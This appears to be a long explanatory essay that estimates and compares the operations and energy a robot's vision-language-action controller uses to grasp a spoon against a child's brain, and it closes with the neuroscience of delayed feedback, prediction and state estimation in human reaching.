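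The planning layer can run on a computer away from the robot, as long as the action layer never has to wait. A plan that arrives a twentieth of a second late is usually still good, but a gap in the motor commands could make the robot drop the spoon. According to Chiam and colleagues, the robot maker Figure runs its Helix model entirely on board, while Physical Intelligence runs π0.7, with 5 billion parameters, on one data-centre chip away from the robot. Nvidia's DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, needs two even more powerful chips to produce about seven chunks a second. A robot that depends on a distant computer also needs a simple onboard program for when the connection fails.

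Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots one data-centre chip could serve with DreamZero. With an assumed network delay of 10 milliseconds and 1.6 seconds of movement from each computation, an Nvidia B300 could serve seven robots in turn without making any of them wait for instructions. To reach this speed, they cut the refinement to a single pass without the retraining meant to go with it, and they did not check the quality of the resulting movements.

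DreamZero also requires many operations, because it generates video of the predicted future and derives the movement from that. By the usual rule, each pass takes 28 TFLOP per thousand video tokens. Chiam and colleagues mention thousands of tokens per computation. With 3,000 tokens and a single pass per computation, the four computations needed to cover five seconds would take about 340 TFLOP, nine times FastWAM's total.

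The onboard computer is often Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which is made for robots. Zhou and colleagues give its peak speed as 250 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Advertised speeds for such chips can be several times higher because they often refer to arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers. The StarVLA grasp averages under 4 TFLOP/s, or about 1.5% of Thor's peak, so Thor has more than enough capacity for the total amount of arithmetic.

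A fast response is harder to achieve. Thor's peak arithmetic speed is about 50% higher than the RTX 4090's, but it fetches data from memory at only 270 gigabytes a second, compared with 1,000 for the RTX 4090. Zhou and colleagues' results imply that Thor produces about 9 π0.5 chunks a second with well-tuned software, while the RTX 4090 produces about 22. For the action expert's feed-forward calculation, Thor would need 1.1 microseconds for the arithmetic and nearly 30 to fetch the data, so the number of operations is a poor predictor of how quickly such a robot can react.

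### Consulting a reasoning model first

A robot might also get an instruction such as "bring me something to eat this yoghurt with". Suppose it sends the request to a large language model, which writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it settles on the spoon. Chiam and colleagues say that the largest language models have trillions of parameters. With one trillion, all of them in use for every token, the reasoning takes

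1,000 tokens × 1 trillion parameters × 2 = 2,000 TFLOP

which is about a hundred times the cost of the StarVLA grasp. Many large models use only part of the network for each token. If a tenth of the parameters were active, the reasoning would take 200 TFLOP, still ten times the grasp. Reading the pictures and the request would add to this, at about the same cost per token.

| Five-second grasp | Total operations |
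|---|---|
| LiLa-WAM, ten chunks | 4.7 TFLOP |
| StarVLA, ten chunks | 19 TFLOP |
| FastWAM, ten chunks | 37 TFLOP |
| StarVLA after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, 100 billion parameters active | 219 TFLOP |
| StarVLA after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, 1 trillion parameters active | 2,019 TFLOP |

The reasoning model would have to run in a data centre, because its trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 2,000 gigabytes of memory and Thor has 128.

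Whether this computation should count toward picking up the spoon is debatable. One plan might cover laying a whole table, and 2,000 TFLOP spread over twenty pieces of cutlery is 100 TFLOP each. A toddler who reaches for a spoon in front of her presumably does nothing much like writing a page of reasoning first. The fairest comparison is with a robot that already has the instruction, unless the child also has to work out what to fetch.

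### How much of the computation is necessary

A robot can save operations by using fewer refinement passes. Liang and colleagues trained a network to predict either the finished movement or the difference between the finished movement and the starting noise, as in the elbow example. Predicting the finished movement works better when the chunk is mostly noise, and predicting the difference works better near the end. If 1% of the noise remains, a 5-degree error in the predicted difference shifts the elbow by only 0.05 degrees, while the same error in the predicted finished movement shifts it by the full 5 degrees.

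Training on both improved even the first prediction. On RoboTwin, the new version of StarVLA succeeded 61.4% of the time with one pass, compared with 60.0% for the best conventional version with sixteen. The time per chunk fell from 191 milliseconds to 62. FastWAM, however, generally did worse with the new method than with ordinary difference prediction, which its networks had learned in earlier training.

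The choice of model can matter even more. On RoboTwin, LiLa-WAM used about a ninth as many operations per chunk as FastWAM, and its best version succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 73% for FastWAM. LiLa-WAM also learned from 550 demonstrations per task, compared with FastWAM's 50, so the smaller network alone does not explain the result. The extra training data may have made up for less computation at run time.

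Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AC²-VLA*, left a large model intact and tried to skip the computation it did not need at each moment. They added a small network, called a router, that receives the robot's previous movement and summaries of the image and the instruction. The router can reuse an earlier description of the scene, discard image tokens that seem irrelevant, or skip some of the model's layers. The idea is that an arm crossing an empty stretch of table probably needs less computation than fingers closing on a handle, even if the view is more complicated during the crossing. They trained the router by having the reduced model imitate the full one.

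This cut the operations to 29.4% of the full model's and increased speed at most 1.79-fold. The full model was CogACT, whose vision-language part has 7 billion parameters, and the tests took place in SIMPLER, a simulation that includes a Google robot. Average success was 76.8% with the router and 74.8% without it in one set of tests, and 61.6% and 61.3% in another. With the router, success at picking up a can rose from 91% to 97% in the first set, while success at putting an apple in a drawer fell from 51% to 47%. Most of the comparison figures came from CogACT's own publication, so differences of a few points may mean little. Removing about 70% of the operations therefore seems to have made no clear difference to average success in these simulated tasks. If StarVLA allowed the same reduction, which nobody has shown, its grasp would take under 6 TFLOP.

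A factory robot that packs the same box all day sees nearly the same images each time, and Zhou and colleagues found in *rMuscle* that many of the numbers inside π0.5 are nearly the same too. Their system therefore looks up a similar moment from an earlier run and reuses some of the results. In the feed-forward steps of the vision-language model, it recalculates only the 40% of image tokens that have changed most and reuses the earlier results for the others. In most passes of the action expert, it updates only half of the units. If no earlier image is similar enough, it runs the full model for the rest of that attempt.

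With these shortcuts, π0.5 ran 1.29 times as fast as with the best existing software on the RTX 4090, and 1.42 times as fast on Thor. Its success rate stayed at 35.2% on RoboTwin. On real robots, it stayed at 76% for placing two bottles in a box and 84% for packing furniture parts on a conveyor, in 50 trials with the shortcuts and 50 without. These are repetitive jobs at fixed stations, and the program needs between 200 and 800 stored moments per task. It could reuse much less in a kitchen where the spoon is in a different place every day.

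The shortcuts probably do not reduce the total computation. Storing all the old results would take too much memory, so the program keeps the old pictures and recalculates the results while the arm is moving. By default, it follows four earlier runs at once, so each new chunk requires about four recalculations, each a full run of the vision-language model that takes around 25 milliseconds. The robot waits about 10 milliseconds less per chunk, but the program does perhaps 100 milliseconds of extra work in the background.

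A much smaller controller can do surprisingly well in simulation. *PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) describes one with only 675,732 trained parameters, thousands of times fewer than the models above. It relies on two existing networks, one for pictures and one for sentences, which have tens of millions of parameters between them. Neither was trained on robot data, and both were left unchanged. The controller predicts the next camera and joint-sensor readings. When the actual readings differ from the prediction, it adjusts its internal state ten times to better fit the last 40 time steps, then produces the next movement.

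PredVLA succeeded in 83% to 89% of attempts on LIBERO's three sets of short tasks, but in only 41% on the set of longer ones. It averaged 75% over all four sets. An ordinary network of about the same size, with the same image and sentence networks and trained on the same demonstrations, reached 20%. Sawada and Kasahara cite 76.5% for OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, though the test procedures differed.

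The paper does not give the number of operations per movement, but it can be estimated. Each adjustment runs the small controller forwards and backwards over 40 time steps, and ten adjustments take about 1 billion FLOP. The image network uses a few billion FLOP per picture and processes two pictures every fourth step. The total is around 3 billion FLOP per step, or about 0.3 TFLOP for five seconds at the measured rate of 21.6 steps a second, roughly a sixtieth of StarVLA's total. Even so, each step took 46 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a fast graphics card, presumably because many of the small calculations cannot start until the previous one finishes.

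PredVLA shows that these simulated tasks need very little computation, but it does not show the same for picking up spoons in general. Sawada and Kasahara used one simulated robot arm and trained a separate controller for each set of tasks. When they switched off all correction from the cameras and joint sensors during a test, the controller still succeeded in 74% to 79% of the short tasks from the instruction alone. The objects must usually have been close to where they were in training, and a robot can't rely on that when picking up a real spoon from a real table.

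### A program made only for grasping

Suppose instead that a robot only has to lift loose spoons off a tray with a gripper that comes straight down. In each picture, its program needs to find two numbers for a spoon's position and one for its angle, and it can then calculate the arm's path with ordinary geometry. Suppose also that a small network finds the three numbers and uses about as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, the image classifier in Carlsmith's estimate, which uses a billion FLOP per picture. The robot would need about 0.001 TFLOP if it analysed one picture. If it analysed 30 pictures a second for the full five seconds, it would need 0.15 TFLOP, less than a hundredth of StarVLA's total.

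These figures are a guess at a plausible design, but they don't seem absurdly low compared with older systems. The programs Moravec recalled for finding objects in a jumbled bin took about 36 billion instructions (0.036 trillion). Chiam and colleagues note that factories have run robots with hand-written movement rules on small built-in computers for decades, and that small networks trained for one task fit easily on a robot.

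The spoon program saves computation but is less flexible. It could not follow an instruction to take the fork, and it might fail if a cup stood over the spoon and the gripper had to come in from the side. An engineer would have to foresee each such case or collect new examples for it. By contrast, a single trained StarVLA network in Liang and colleagues' real-robot test could open a drawer, pick up cubes and grasp the rod, though it often failed. A network of this kind normally runs nearly all its parameters for every chunk, including those useful mainly for drawers and cubes, so much of its computation for each spoon probably comes from its ability to do other tasks.

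## Operations and energy for one grasp, compared

By the central estimates, a robot picking up a spoon performs about a fiftieth as many operations as a child, but its computer uses six to eleven times as much energy as the child's brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the child's brain performs 10^15 FLOP during a one-second reach, while the robot runs ten StarVLA chunks of 1.9 TFLOP each, or 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP in total. The ranges between the low and high estimates overlap, so neither result is secure.

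| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, child (FLOP) | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |
| Operations, robot (FLOP) | 4.7 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^15 |
| Energy, child's brain | 2 J | 20 J | 100 J |
| Energy, robot's computer | 35 J | 115 to 229 J | about 1,100 J |

The child's operation counts assume her whole brain works on the reach for one second, at the lowest, central and highest rates that Carlsmith considers plausible. The robot's three counts are for LiLa-WAM, StarVLA, and StarVLA after a trillion-parameter language model has written 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The robot's energy figures are based on π0.5 because researchers have measured that model's energy use. A low figure for the child could go with a high one for the robot, because the columns do not represent scenarios.

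### Assumptions that reverse the result

The two operation counts are equal if the brain performs 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of the plausible range. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Child (FLOP) | Robot (FLOP) | Robot ÷ child |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 0.02 |
| Brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^13 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1.9 |
| Reach uses a tenth of the brain | 10^14 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 0.19 |
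| Child also takes five seconds | 5 × 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 0.004 |
| Robot takes twenty seconds | 10^15 | 7.6 × 10^13 | 0.08 |
| Robot retries, succeeding 38% of the time | 10^15 | 5.0 × 10^13 | 0.05 |
| Robot computes without pausing | 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 0.12 |
| Robot runs DreamZero in a data centre | 10^15 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 0.34 |
| Robot consults a trillion-parameter model first | 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 2.0 |

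Only the lowest estimate of the brain's computing rate or the long reasoning is enough on its own to reverse the result. Slowness and retries matter little. At two action chunks a second, StarVLA would have to keep trying to grasp the spoon for more than four minutes to reach 10^15 FLOP.

Changing two assumptions together can easily make the robot perform more operations than the child. If the reach uses a tenth of the brain, StarVLA running without a pause performs slightly more operations than the child, and DreamZero performs over three times as many. If the whole brain performs only 10^14 FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper bound, a tenth of it performs 10^13, and the ordinary StarVLA grasp takes about twice as many operations as the child's. The child probably performs more, but the margin depends on assumptions that reasonable people dispute.

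### Joules for the brain and the computer

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. Chugani, Phelps and Mazziotta (1987) measured children's brains with positron emission tomography, a scan that tracks how fast tissue takes up glucose. Glucose use per gram of cortex reached the adult rate at around age two and roughly twice that rate by about four, then declined from around nine. A two-year-old's brain is somewhat smaller than an adult's, so 20 watts is a reasonable figure for her too, though perhaps slightly high.

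At 20 watts, the brain uses 20 joules in a one-second reach. If a tenth of the brain handles the reach, its share is 2 joules, and if the reach takes five seconds and the whole brain counts, the total is 100 joules. The brain would use most of this energy anyway, so the reach itself probably adds much less.

*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) measured π0.5's energy use on three machines, averaging 50 runs after a warm-up. On the Jetson Thor, power entering the whole module was read every 10 milliseconds. Each run produces one chunk and used 11.5 to 22.9 joules with 16-bit numbers, depending on the software. Dividing by the running times gives a draw of roughly 70 to 90 watts during a run. An H100 data-centre card drew roughly 160 to 300 watts but finished sooner, so it used about the same energy per run, 9.6 to 20.9 joules. The H100 figures exclude the rest of the computer.

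Ten runs on Thor therefore take 115 to 229 joules, compared with 20 for the child's brain. The child finishes in one second, while the robot takes five. Her brain would use 100 joules in five seconds, so it consumes energy at a similar rate to the robot's computer, and she uses less per grasp mainly because she is faster. The robot's actual total should be higher, because Thor also draws power between runs. Bukhari and colleagues ran ten complete simulated tasks on Thor and measured 556 joules per task, though this includes the energy for running the simulator.

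The low figure of 35 joules assumes the robot needs only three runs, as it might with longer chunks. A smaller model may also save energy, but its speed alone is not enough to calculate how much. The model in *TurboVLA* (2026) produces about 32 chunks a second on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The card is rated for a maximum of 450 watts, so each chunk takes at most about 14 joules, and possibly much less.

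The high figure adds one written reply from a planning model. In *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026), a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters used 943 joules on a Jetson board to produce 256 tokens. The child's brain would use that much energy in 47 seconds. A 50 watt-hour battery could power at most 191 such replies, with no energy left to move the robot.

Movement can take more energy than computation. Suppose the child's arm weighs 600 grams and she raises it and a 50-gram spoon by 10 centimetres. The lift takes about 0.6 joules of mechanical work, but she uses around 3 joules because muscles turn only about a fifth to a quarter of their fuel into work. Accelerating the arm and keeping the muscles tense adds a little. Universal Robots rates its UR5e arm, which weighs about 20 kilograms, at roughly 200 watts in moderate use. Over five seconds that is 1,000 joules,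 several times what the robot's computer uses. A light hobby arm would need far less, but with an industrial arm, most of the energy the robot uses beyond the child's goes into moving the arm and keeping it powered.

### Operations per joule

At 20 watts, the brain performs

lowest: 10^13 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule

central: 10^15 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule

highest: 10^17 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule

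Bukhari and colleagues' timings imply that one run of the official π0.5 program takes about 4.5 TFLOP, somewhat more than the 3.3 from the two-FLOP-per-parameter rule. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) implies a similar figure of around 3.4 TFLOP or more. It assumes that the older Jetson AGX Orin can sustain 17.2 TFLOP/s and estimates that five π0.5 runs a second approach or exceed this. Using π0.5 instead of StarVLA would about double the robot's central figure, which would still be well below the child's.

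Thor performs 4.5 TFLOP per run using 11.5 joules, or about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. The brain's FLOP per joule is about the same in the lowest case, 130 times as high in the central case and 13,000 times as high in the highest case.

However, the energy for the reach is 20 joules in all three cases. The uncertainty about the brain's operations only affects how to explain that figure. The brain may get the spoon with a method that needs few operations, or it may perform many operations that each use very little energy.

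### Why an operation costs a chip more

A chip has to fetch a network's weights from memory, whereas a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, so a brain only has to move the pulses. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* estimates that moving the weights of a brain-sized network 3 centimetres from memory to processor would take about 3,000 joules per pass, or 300 kilowatts at 100 passes a second.

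Robot models are much smaller, but fetching weights slows them down too, including π0.5's action expert. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) reports that generating movements on a Jetson takes 20 to 150 operations per byte of weights, while the chip could do about 1,900 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. In *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), memory speed limited π0.5 for 58% of its running time on an RTX 4090. *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025) says moving data uses up to 90% of the energy for some networks on ordinary processors.

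That share may be too high for π0.5 if it means only fetching weights from memory. One run fetches roughly 14 gigabytes of weights, because the action expert reloads its weights on each of its ten passes. By Cannell's estimate of the energy used by wires, this takes about a third of a joule of the 11.5. His figure leaves out the memory cells and all movement within the processor, but the chip probably also wastes a good deal of energy while idle. On the H100, the ordinary version of the official π0.5 program used 19.7 joules per run, while a compiled version, which does nearly the same arithmetic with less idle time, used 9.6.

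Sparse firing may also save the brain energy. By Carlsmith's figures, most neurons are silent most of the time, and a silent neuron sends no signals. A graphics chip, by contrast, normally multiplies by every weight, even when the input is zero.

The brain also uses less precise signals. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits per synapse, while π0.5 usually runs with 16-bit numbers. *SparrowSNN* (2024) gives 0.13 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one multiplication and addition with 8-bit inputs on a 22-nanometre chip. A standard estimate for 32-bit numbers on an older 45-nanometre chip is 4.6 picojoules. The newer chip's better transistors account for part of that difference.

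Storing weights in fewer bits does not save energy by itself. On Thor, Bukhari and colleagues' 4-bit versions of π0.5 used less than half as much memory as the 16-bit version running the same software, but 15% to 20% more energy. The chip had to either convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, a step the brain does not have, or use slower routines for low-precision numbers.

### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

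The brain's estimated efficiency advantage is much smaller over an AI chip than over a supercomputer, which people often use as the comparison when they call the brain vastly more efficient. Carlsmith puts Japan's Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. It draws around 30 megawatts, so it performs about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP per joule, and the central estimate for the brain is nearly 4,000 times as high. But Fugaku uses general-purpose processors, which are poor at this kind of arithmetic. An H100 can in principle perform 835 TFLOP/s at 400 watts, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The central estimate for the brain is only about 24 times that, and the lowest estimate is a quarter of it. In practice, π0.5 gets less than a quarter of the H100's peak efficiency, so comparisons with peak figures make the chip look more efficient than it is in use.

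The comparison improves for computers if it counts energy from sunlight onward. Crops capture around 1% of sunlight and solar panels around 20%, so a solar-powered computer has about a twentyfold advantage in energy supply over a brain fed on vegetables, and a larger one over a brain fed on meat. But this advantage reflects farming and digestion rather than computation, and a comparison that includes food production should also include chip manufacturing.

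Cannell argues from physics that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible energy efficiency for a machine of its size. He estimates that carrying signals along its wiring should take at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and computation at its synapses about the same again, compared with the 10 watts he assumes for the whole brain. He thinks a graphics chip with a similar arithmetic speed uses 30 times the brain's power. Such a chip has less than a thousandth of the memory needed, so a brain-sized network would have to be spread over about 1,000 chips, which could run 1,000 copies of it at once. An estimate in the discussion of *Brain Efficiency* is about a kilowatt per copy, which is 100 times the brain's power but only ten times the whole body's.

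Critics objected that moving a bit does not erase it, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for a wire. Cannell replied that electrical wires and nerve fibres lose energy along their whole length, and that light, which can avoid this loss, needs components too large for the short connections inside a chip. His limit therefore seems to apply to machines built roughly like brains and present chips, but perhaps not to every possible machine. A brain near the limit for each operation could also still use more operations than necessary to pick up a spoon.

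Energy efficiency matters for a robot that runs on a battery, because the robot cannot draw 10,000 times the brain's power, which is 200 kilowatts. A computer in a data centre can, and the electricity would cost $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Some people think efficiency hardly matters because electricity is so cheap, which is fair for data centres.

### A robot controller that uses spikes

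Some engineers try to match the brain's low energy use with spiking neural networks. A unit in such a network sends nothing until its accumulated input crosses a threshold. Then it sends a pulse, or spike, and the next layer adds the corresponding weights to its totals without needing to multiply.

*Spiking World-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SpikingWAM, a robot controller built mostly from such units. A small spiking network finds a few key points on the objects named in the instruction, such as a cube's centre and faces. The controller receives these points and the positions of the arm's joints, but no picture of the background. During training, the controller also learns to predict how the points will move, but it does not need to make these predictions when it acts.

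In the real-robot test, a small SO-101 arm at a table with four coloured cubes and two transparent cups was told to put the green cube into the left cup. Liu and colleagues trained SpikingWAM from scratch on 324 demonstrations and used the same demonstrations to adapt two existing vision-language-action models, X-VLA and π0.5. They gave each model ten trials.

| Model | Successes | Estimated energy per plan | Time per plan on an H100 |
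|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 5 of 10 | 3.66 J | 63 ms |
| π0.5 | 8 of 10 | 8.74 J | 137 ms |
| SpikingWAM | 7 of 10 | 0.00307 J | 4.4 ms |

A plan here is one computed chunk. On these figures, SpikingWAM uses about 1,200 times less energy than X-VLA and 2,800 times less than π0.5. Ten trials are too few to show which model succeeds most often.

Liu and colleagues estimated those joules by counting operations and assigning 0.9 picojoules to each addition triggered by a spike and 4.6 to each multiplication with addition, the standard values for a 45-nanometre chip. *SpikeAD* (2026), which uses the same values for object detection, says that they leave out memory access, data movement, routing and control. These can account for most of the energy a real chip uses. For π0.5, the estimate of 8.74 joules happens to be close to the 9.6 to 20.9 that Bukhari and colleagues measured on an H100, presumably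 because arithmetic on the older 45-nanometre chip uses more energy, which offsets the omissions.

The energy estimate for SpikingWAM is probably far below what the test hardware used. Liu and colleagues timed all three models on an H100, which is not designed for spiking models. Even if the card drew only 100 watts, it would use 0.44 joules in 4.4 milliseconds, over 140 times the estimate. The actual energy saving over π0.5 on that card was probably closer to the 31-fold difference in running time.

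Spikes also explain only part of the low estimate. On simulated tasks, a non-spiking model that received key points needed an estimated 0.093 joules per plan, excluding the work of finding those points in the images. That is about a hundredth of the estimate for π0.5 on the real robot. Using spikes and passing on only what had changed since the last run cut the energy by another factor of 12. Running the network once per plan instead of 30 times cut it by a further factor of seven, but on the real robot the network still ran 15 times per plan.

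The operation count is impressively low even without the energy claim. At 0.9 picojoules per addition, the 0.00307 joules used for one plan is enough for at most 3.4 billion additions. Ten plans would take at most 34 billion, less than 1/500 of the operations in the StarVLA grasp. But the vision networks had been trained to find these cubes and cups, and would need new training to find a spoon.

To deliver the estimated saving, a chip would have to avoid most of the memory traffic. *SparrowSNN* explains that in an ordinary digital spiking chip, every spike makes the chip fetch a weight, read the receiving unit's running total and write back the new one, and that these steps use much more energy than the addition. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) finds that spiking networks save energy on data movement only if spikes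 are rare enough and the hardware takes advantage of it. One alternative is to add up the signals as electric currents in the memory itself. *Memristor-Based Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Task* (2026) puts the energy saving from such a circuit at 12.7-fold over a digital one, for a network with 30 hidden neurons, but the figure compares a simulation of the in-memory circuit with an estimate for the digital one.

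## How the nervous system controls a reach with slow signals

A pulse in a neuron lasts about a millisecond, but a person who sees her hand going off course needs a tenth of a second or more to start correcting it. A fast reach peaks at about a metre per second, so the hand may travel another 10 centimetres before the correction begins. People can still reach objects, partly because the brain limits how much it has to process and partly because it predicts the delayed signals.

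### A reach in milliseconds

The timeline below combines several experiments on adults. Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007), in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, timed the start, top speed and end of the reach in people who pointed quickly at a target when they heard a sound. Cecala, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Done in 65 ms*, report how soon human arm muscles first respond to something the person sees. The time for touch comes from *Fast and accurate edge orientation processing during object manipulation*, in which people felt a dial and then turned it.

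| Time after the spoon appears | Event |
|---|---|
| under 100 ms | Arm muscles can begin to respond |
| about 270 ms | The hand sets off |
| about 520 ms | The hand reaches top speed |
| about 990 ms | The fingers touch the handle |
| about 1,190 ms | The first movement chosen by touch begins |
| about 1,570 ms | The grip is firm and the lift can start |

The last row adds 580 milliseconds, the time between first contact and a firm hold in the video study of grasping. Hands in those videos also took about 0.3 seconds longer to arrive than the pointing hands, so an unhurried adult might start to lift the spoon after 1.9 seconds.

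If something disturbs the arm during a reach, the arm's response time depends on which sense detects the disturbance. Most of the delays below come from *Integration of proprioceptive and visual feedback during online control of reaching* (Kasuga, Crevecoeur and colleagues, 2021). The delay for balance comes from *State Estimation for Early Feedback Responses in Reaching* (Oostwoud Wijdenes and Medendorp, 2017).

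| Signal | Delay | What the response takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle stretch, through the spinal cord | 25 ms | Mainly the size of the push |
| Muscle stretch, through the brain | 60 ms | The target and any obstacles |
| Vision, first response | 90 ms | The size of the error and whether it matters |
| Vision, second response | 130 ms | Obstacles too |
| Touch | about 200 ms | The direction of an edge under the finger |
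| Balance organs in the inner ear | 176 to 240 ms | Movement of the whole body |

The faster responses are simpler. The spinal reflex comes before any voluntary response. *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions* reports that the fastest voluntary response to a stretch takes 90 to 100 milliseconds. The figures for stretch and vision are for muscle activity, and the hand changes course a little later because muscles need time to build up force.

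Delayed feedback can be worse than no feedback. Suppose a person reaching for a spoon corrects her hand's position ten times a second, but sees where her hand was a tenth of a second ago. Each time, she moves her hand by the full distance she sees between it and the spoon. She starts 10 centimetres short and moves 10 centimetres, which brings her hand to the spoon. At the next correction she still sees her hand 10 centimetres short, so she moves another 10 and overshoots. If she continues, her hand will swing back and forth past the spoon indefinitely. She could avoid this by making smaller corrections, which would slow her down, or by working out where her hand is now.

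### Sharp vision and an early grip

Human vision is sharp only in a small central area, about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length. To see the spoon's handle clearly, a person has to point her eyes at it, and her eyes usually get there well before her hand. Limiting sharp vision to a small area saves a great deal of processing. For example, a camera image of 1,000 by 1,000 points has a million values to process. A program that kept full detail in a window of 100 by 100 points and only one point in every 100 elsewhere would have about 20,000, a fiftieth as many, but it would also have to choose where to place the window next.

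Coarse vision is good enough for the first response. In *Stimulus-Locked Responses on Human Upper Limb Muscles and Corrective Reaches*, Kozak, Kreyenmeier and colleagues (2019) recorded arm muscle activity while people reached for striped patches, starting from rest in one experiment and adjusting to a target that jumped mid-reach in the other. Broad stripes were better than fine ones at triggering the fastest muscle responses. A person can therefore probably start or redirect a reach toward a spoon at the edge of vision before their eyes have turned to it.

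The video study found that the hand also starts to form the grasp during the reach. *Visual field preferences of object analysis for grasping with one hand* measured when the gap between thumb and index finger was widest as people reached for narrow and wide objects. For the left hand, the timing did not differ significantly between the two widths, or between objects on the left and on the right. The hand may open on much the same schedule whatever it is about to hold, though failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Shaping the hand while the arm moves saves time, but the brain still has to work out the shape.

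### Predicting where the hand is

An internal model is the nervous system's prediction of what a motor command will do and how the resulting movement will feel. When the brain sends a command to the arm, it also uses a copy of that command to predict where the arm will go. It can finish this prediction before any sensation returns from the arm.

Healthy people reach fairly well without seeing their hand. In *Virtual reality assessment of reaching accuracy in patients with recent cerebellar stroke*, the healthy comparison group missed by an average of 3.3 degrees and took 0.88 seconds with the hand invisible, compared with 2.2 degrees and 0.77 seconds with it visible. They could still feel their arms, so this does not show that prediction guided them.

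Miall and colleagues studied the prediction more directly by disturbing the cerebellum. Their participants moved one hand slowly to the right while goggles blocked their view. When they heard a sound, they had to point quickly at a target they had seen earlier. In half the trials, a coil behind the head delivered three magnetic pulses to the cerebellum between the sound and the start of the reach.

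After the pulses, the 32 participants started their reaches about 5 degrees off course. Miall and colleagues calculated that this direction would have been correct if the hand had been 4 centimetres further back along its path, where it was 138 milliseconds earlier. When another group moved the hand to the left instead, the error reversed and the interval was 134 milliseconds. When the hand was still before the reach, so that old information about its position was still accurate, the pulses had little effect on direction.

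The pulses also startled people and made them react 93 milliseconds sooner. A startling noise alone also sped up their reactions but did not change the direction of the reach, so the startle probably does not explain the error. Pulses to the neck and to two other brain areas had smaller effects. The cerebellum therefore seems to help the brain keep track of where a moving hand is.

People with a damaged cerebellum make the kind of error one would expect from late information. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes a finger-to-nose test in which the patient's finger starts in the right direction, overshoots, hits the cheek and swings back and forth before it settles. *Energy exchanges at contact events guide sensorimotor integration* cites an experiment in which such patients had trouble preparing their muscles for the weight of a falling ball but adjusted normally once they had caught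 it.

In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020) asked 11 patients and 11 healthy people of similar age to bend and straighten the elbow to make a cursor follow an unpredictably moving dot. When the experimenters secretly made the cursor move more or less than the hand, both groups adjusted about equally. But the patients lagged further behind the dot's fast movements. In the best-fitting models, information about the person's own movement arrived 141 to 183 milliseconds late in patients and with no delay in healthy people. Nerve signals always take some time, so healthy people presumably made up for the delay by prediction, perhaps helped by the sense of the arm's position. The patients also responded more slowly to the dot itself, so a lack of prediction may not be their only problem.

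In another experiment, Zimmet and colleagues shifted the cursor according to the arm's acceleration, so that it moved slightly ahead of the hand. The patients' reaches became more accurate, which is good evidence that late information causes at least part of their difficulty.

Researchers still disagree about what the cerebellum does. Some think it mainly handles timing, while others think it generates commands instead of predicting their results. Miall and colleagues argue that if it generated commands, the pulses should also have disrupted reaches that started from rest, but they did not. Miall's team leaves open whether the cerebellum stores the estimate of the hand's position or sends updates to the parietal cortex, a region near the back of the brain that helps represent the body in space.

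### Combining prediction with sensation

A prediction drifts away from the truth if nothing corrects it. State estimation is the calculation that combines it with what the senses report:

new estimate = prediction + gain × error

The error is the difference between a sensory signal and the model's prediction of it. The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error to accept.

Suppose the hand is moving at 50 centimetres per second and the internal model predicts that it is now 12 centimetres from its starting point. An image arrives that is 100 milliseconds old and shows the hand at 8 centimetres. The model's prediction for that earlier moment was 7, so the error is 1 centimetre. With a gain of 0.3, the new estimate is

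12 + 0.3 × (8 − 7) = 12.3 centimetres

Without the model, the brain would have to assume that the hand was still at 8 centimetres, over 4 centimetres behind.

The best gain depends on how reliable the two sources are. If the prediction is typically off by 1 centimetre and vision by 1.5, it is

1² ÷ (1² + 1.5²) = 0.31

Vision is less reliable in fog, so the gain should fall. People appear to make this kind of adjustment. *Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching* (Hoffmann and Crevecoeur, 2024) found that vision contributed less to corrections when it was more uncertain.

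Kasuga and colleagues tested how vision combines with the sense of the arm's position. Thirteen people reached for a target 20 centimetres away while a robotic frame supported the arm. A screen hid the arm, and a cursor showed the position of the fingertip. In some trials the frame pushed the arm sideways, with the cursor either shown or hidden. In others only the cursor drifted, as if the frame had pushed the arm.

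Without the cursor, the muscles responded to a push about as strongly as with it, but less consistently. The cursor's drift alone caused a smaller response. When people both felt and saw a push, the response was smaller than the sum of the two separate responses. The equation above predicts this pattern because, by the time visual information about the push arrives, the faster sense has already corrected most of the estimate and little error remains. In a second experiment, the cursor moved opposite to the push, which left a large error, and vision had a strong effect.

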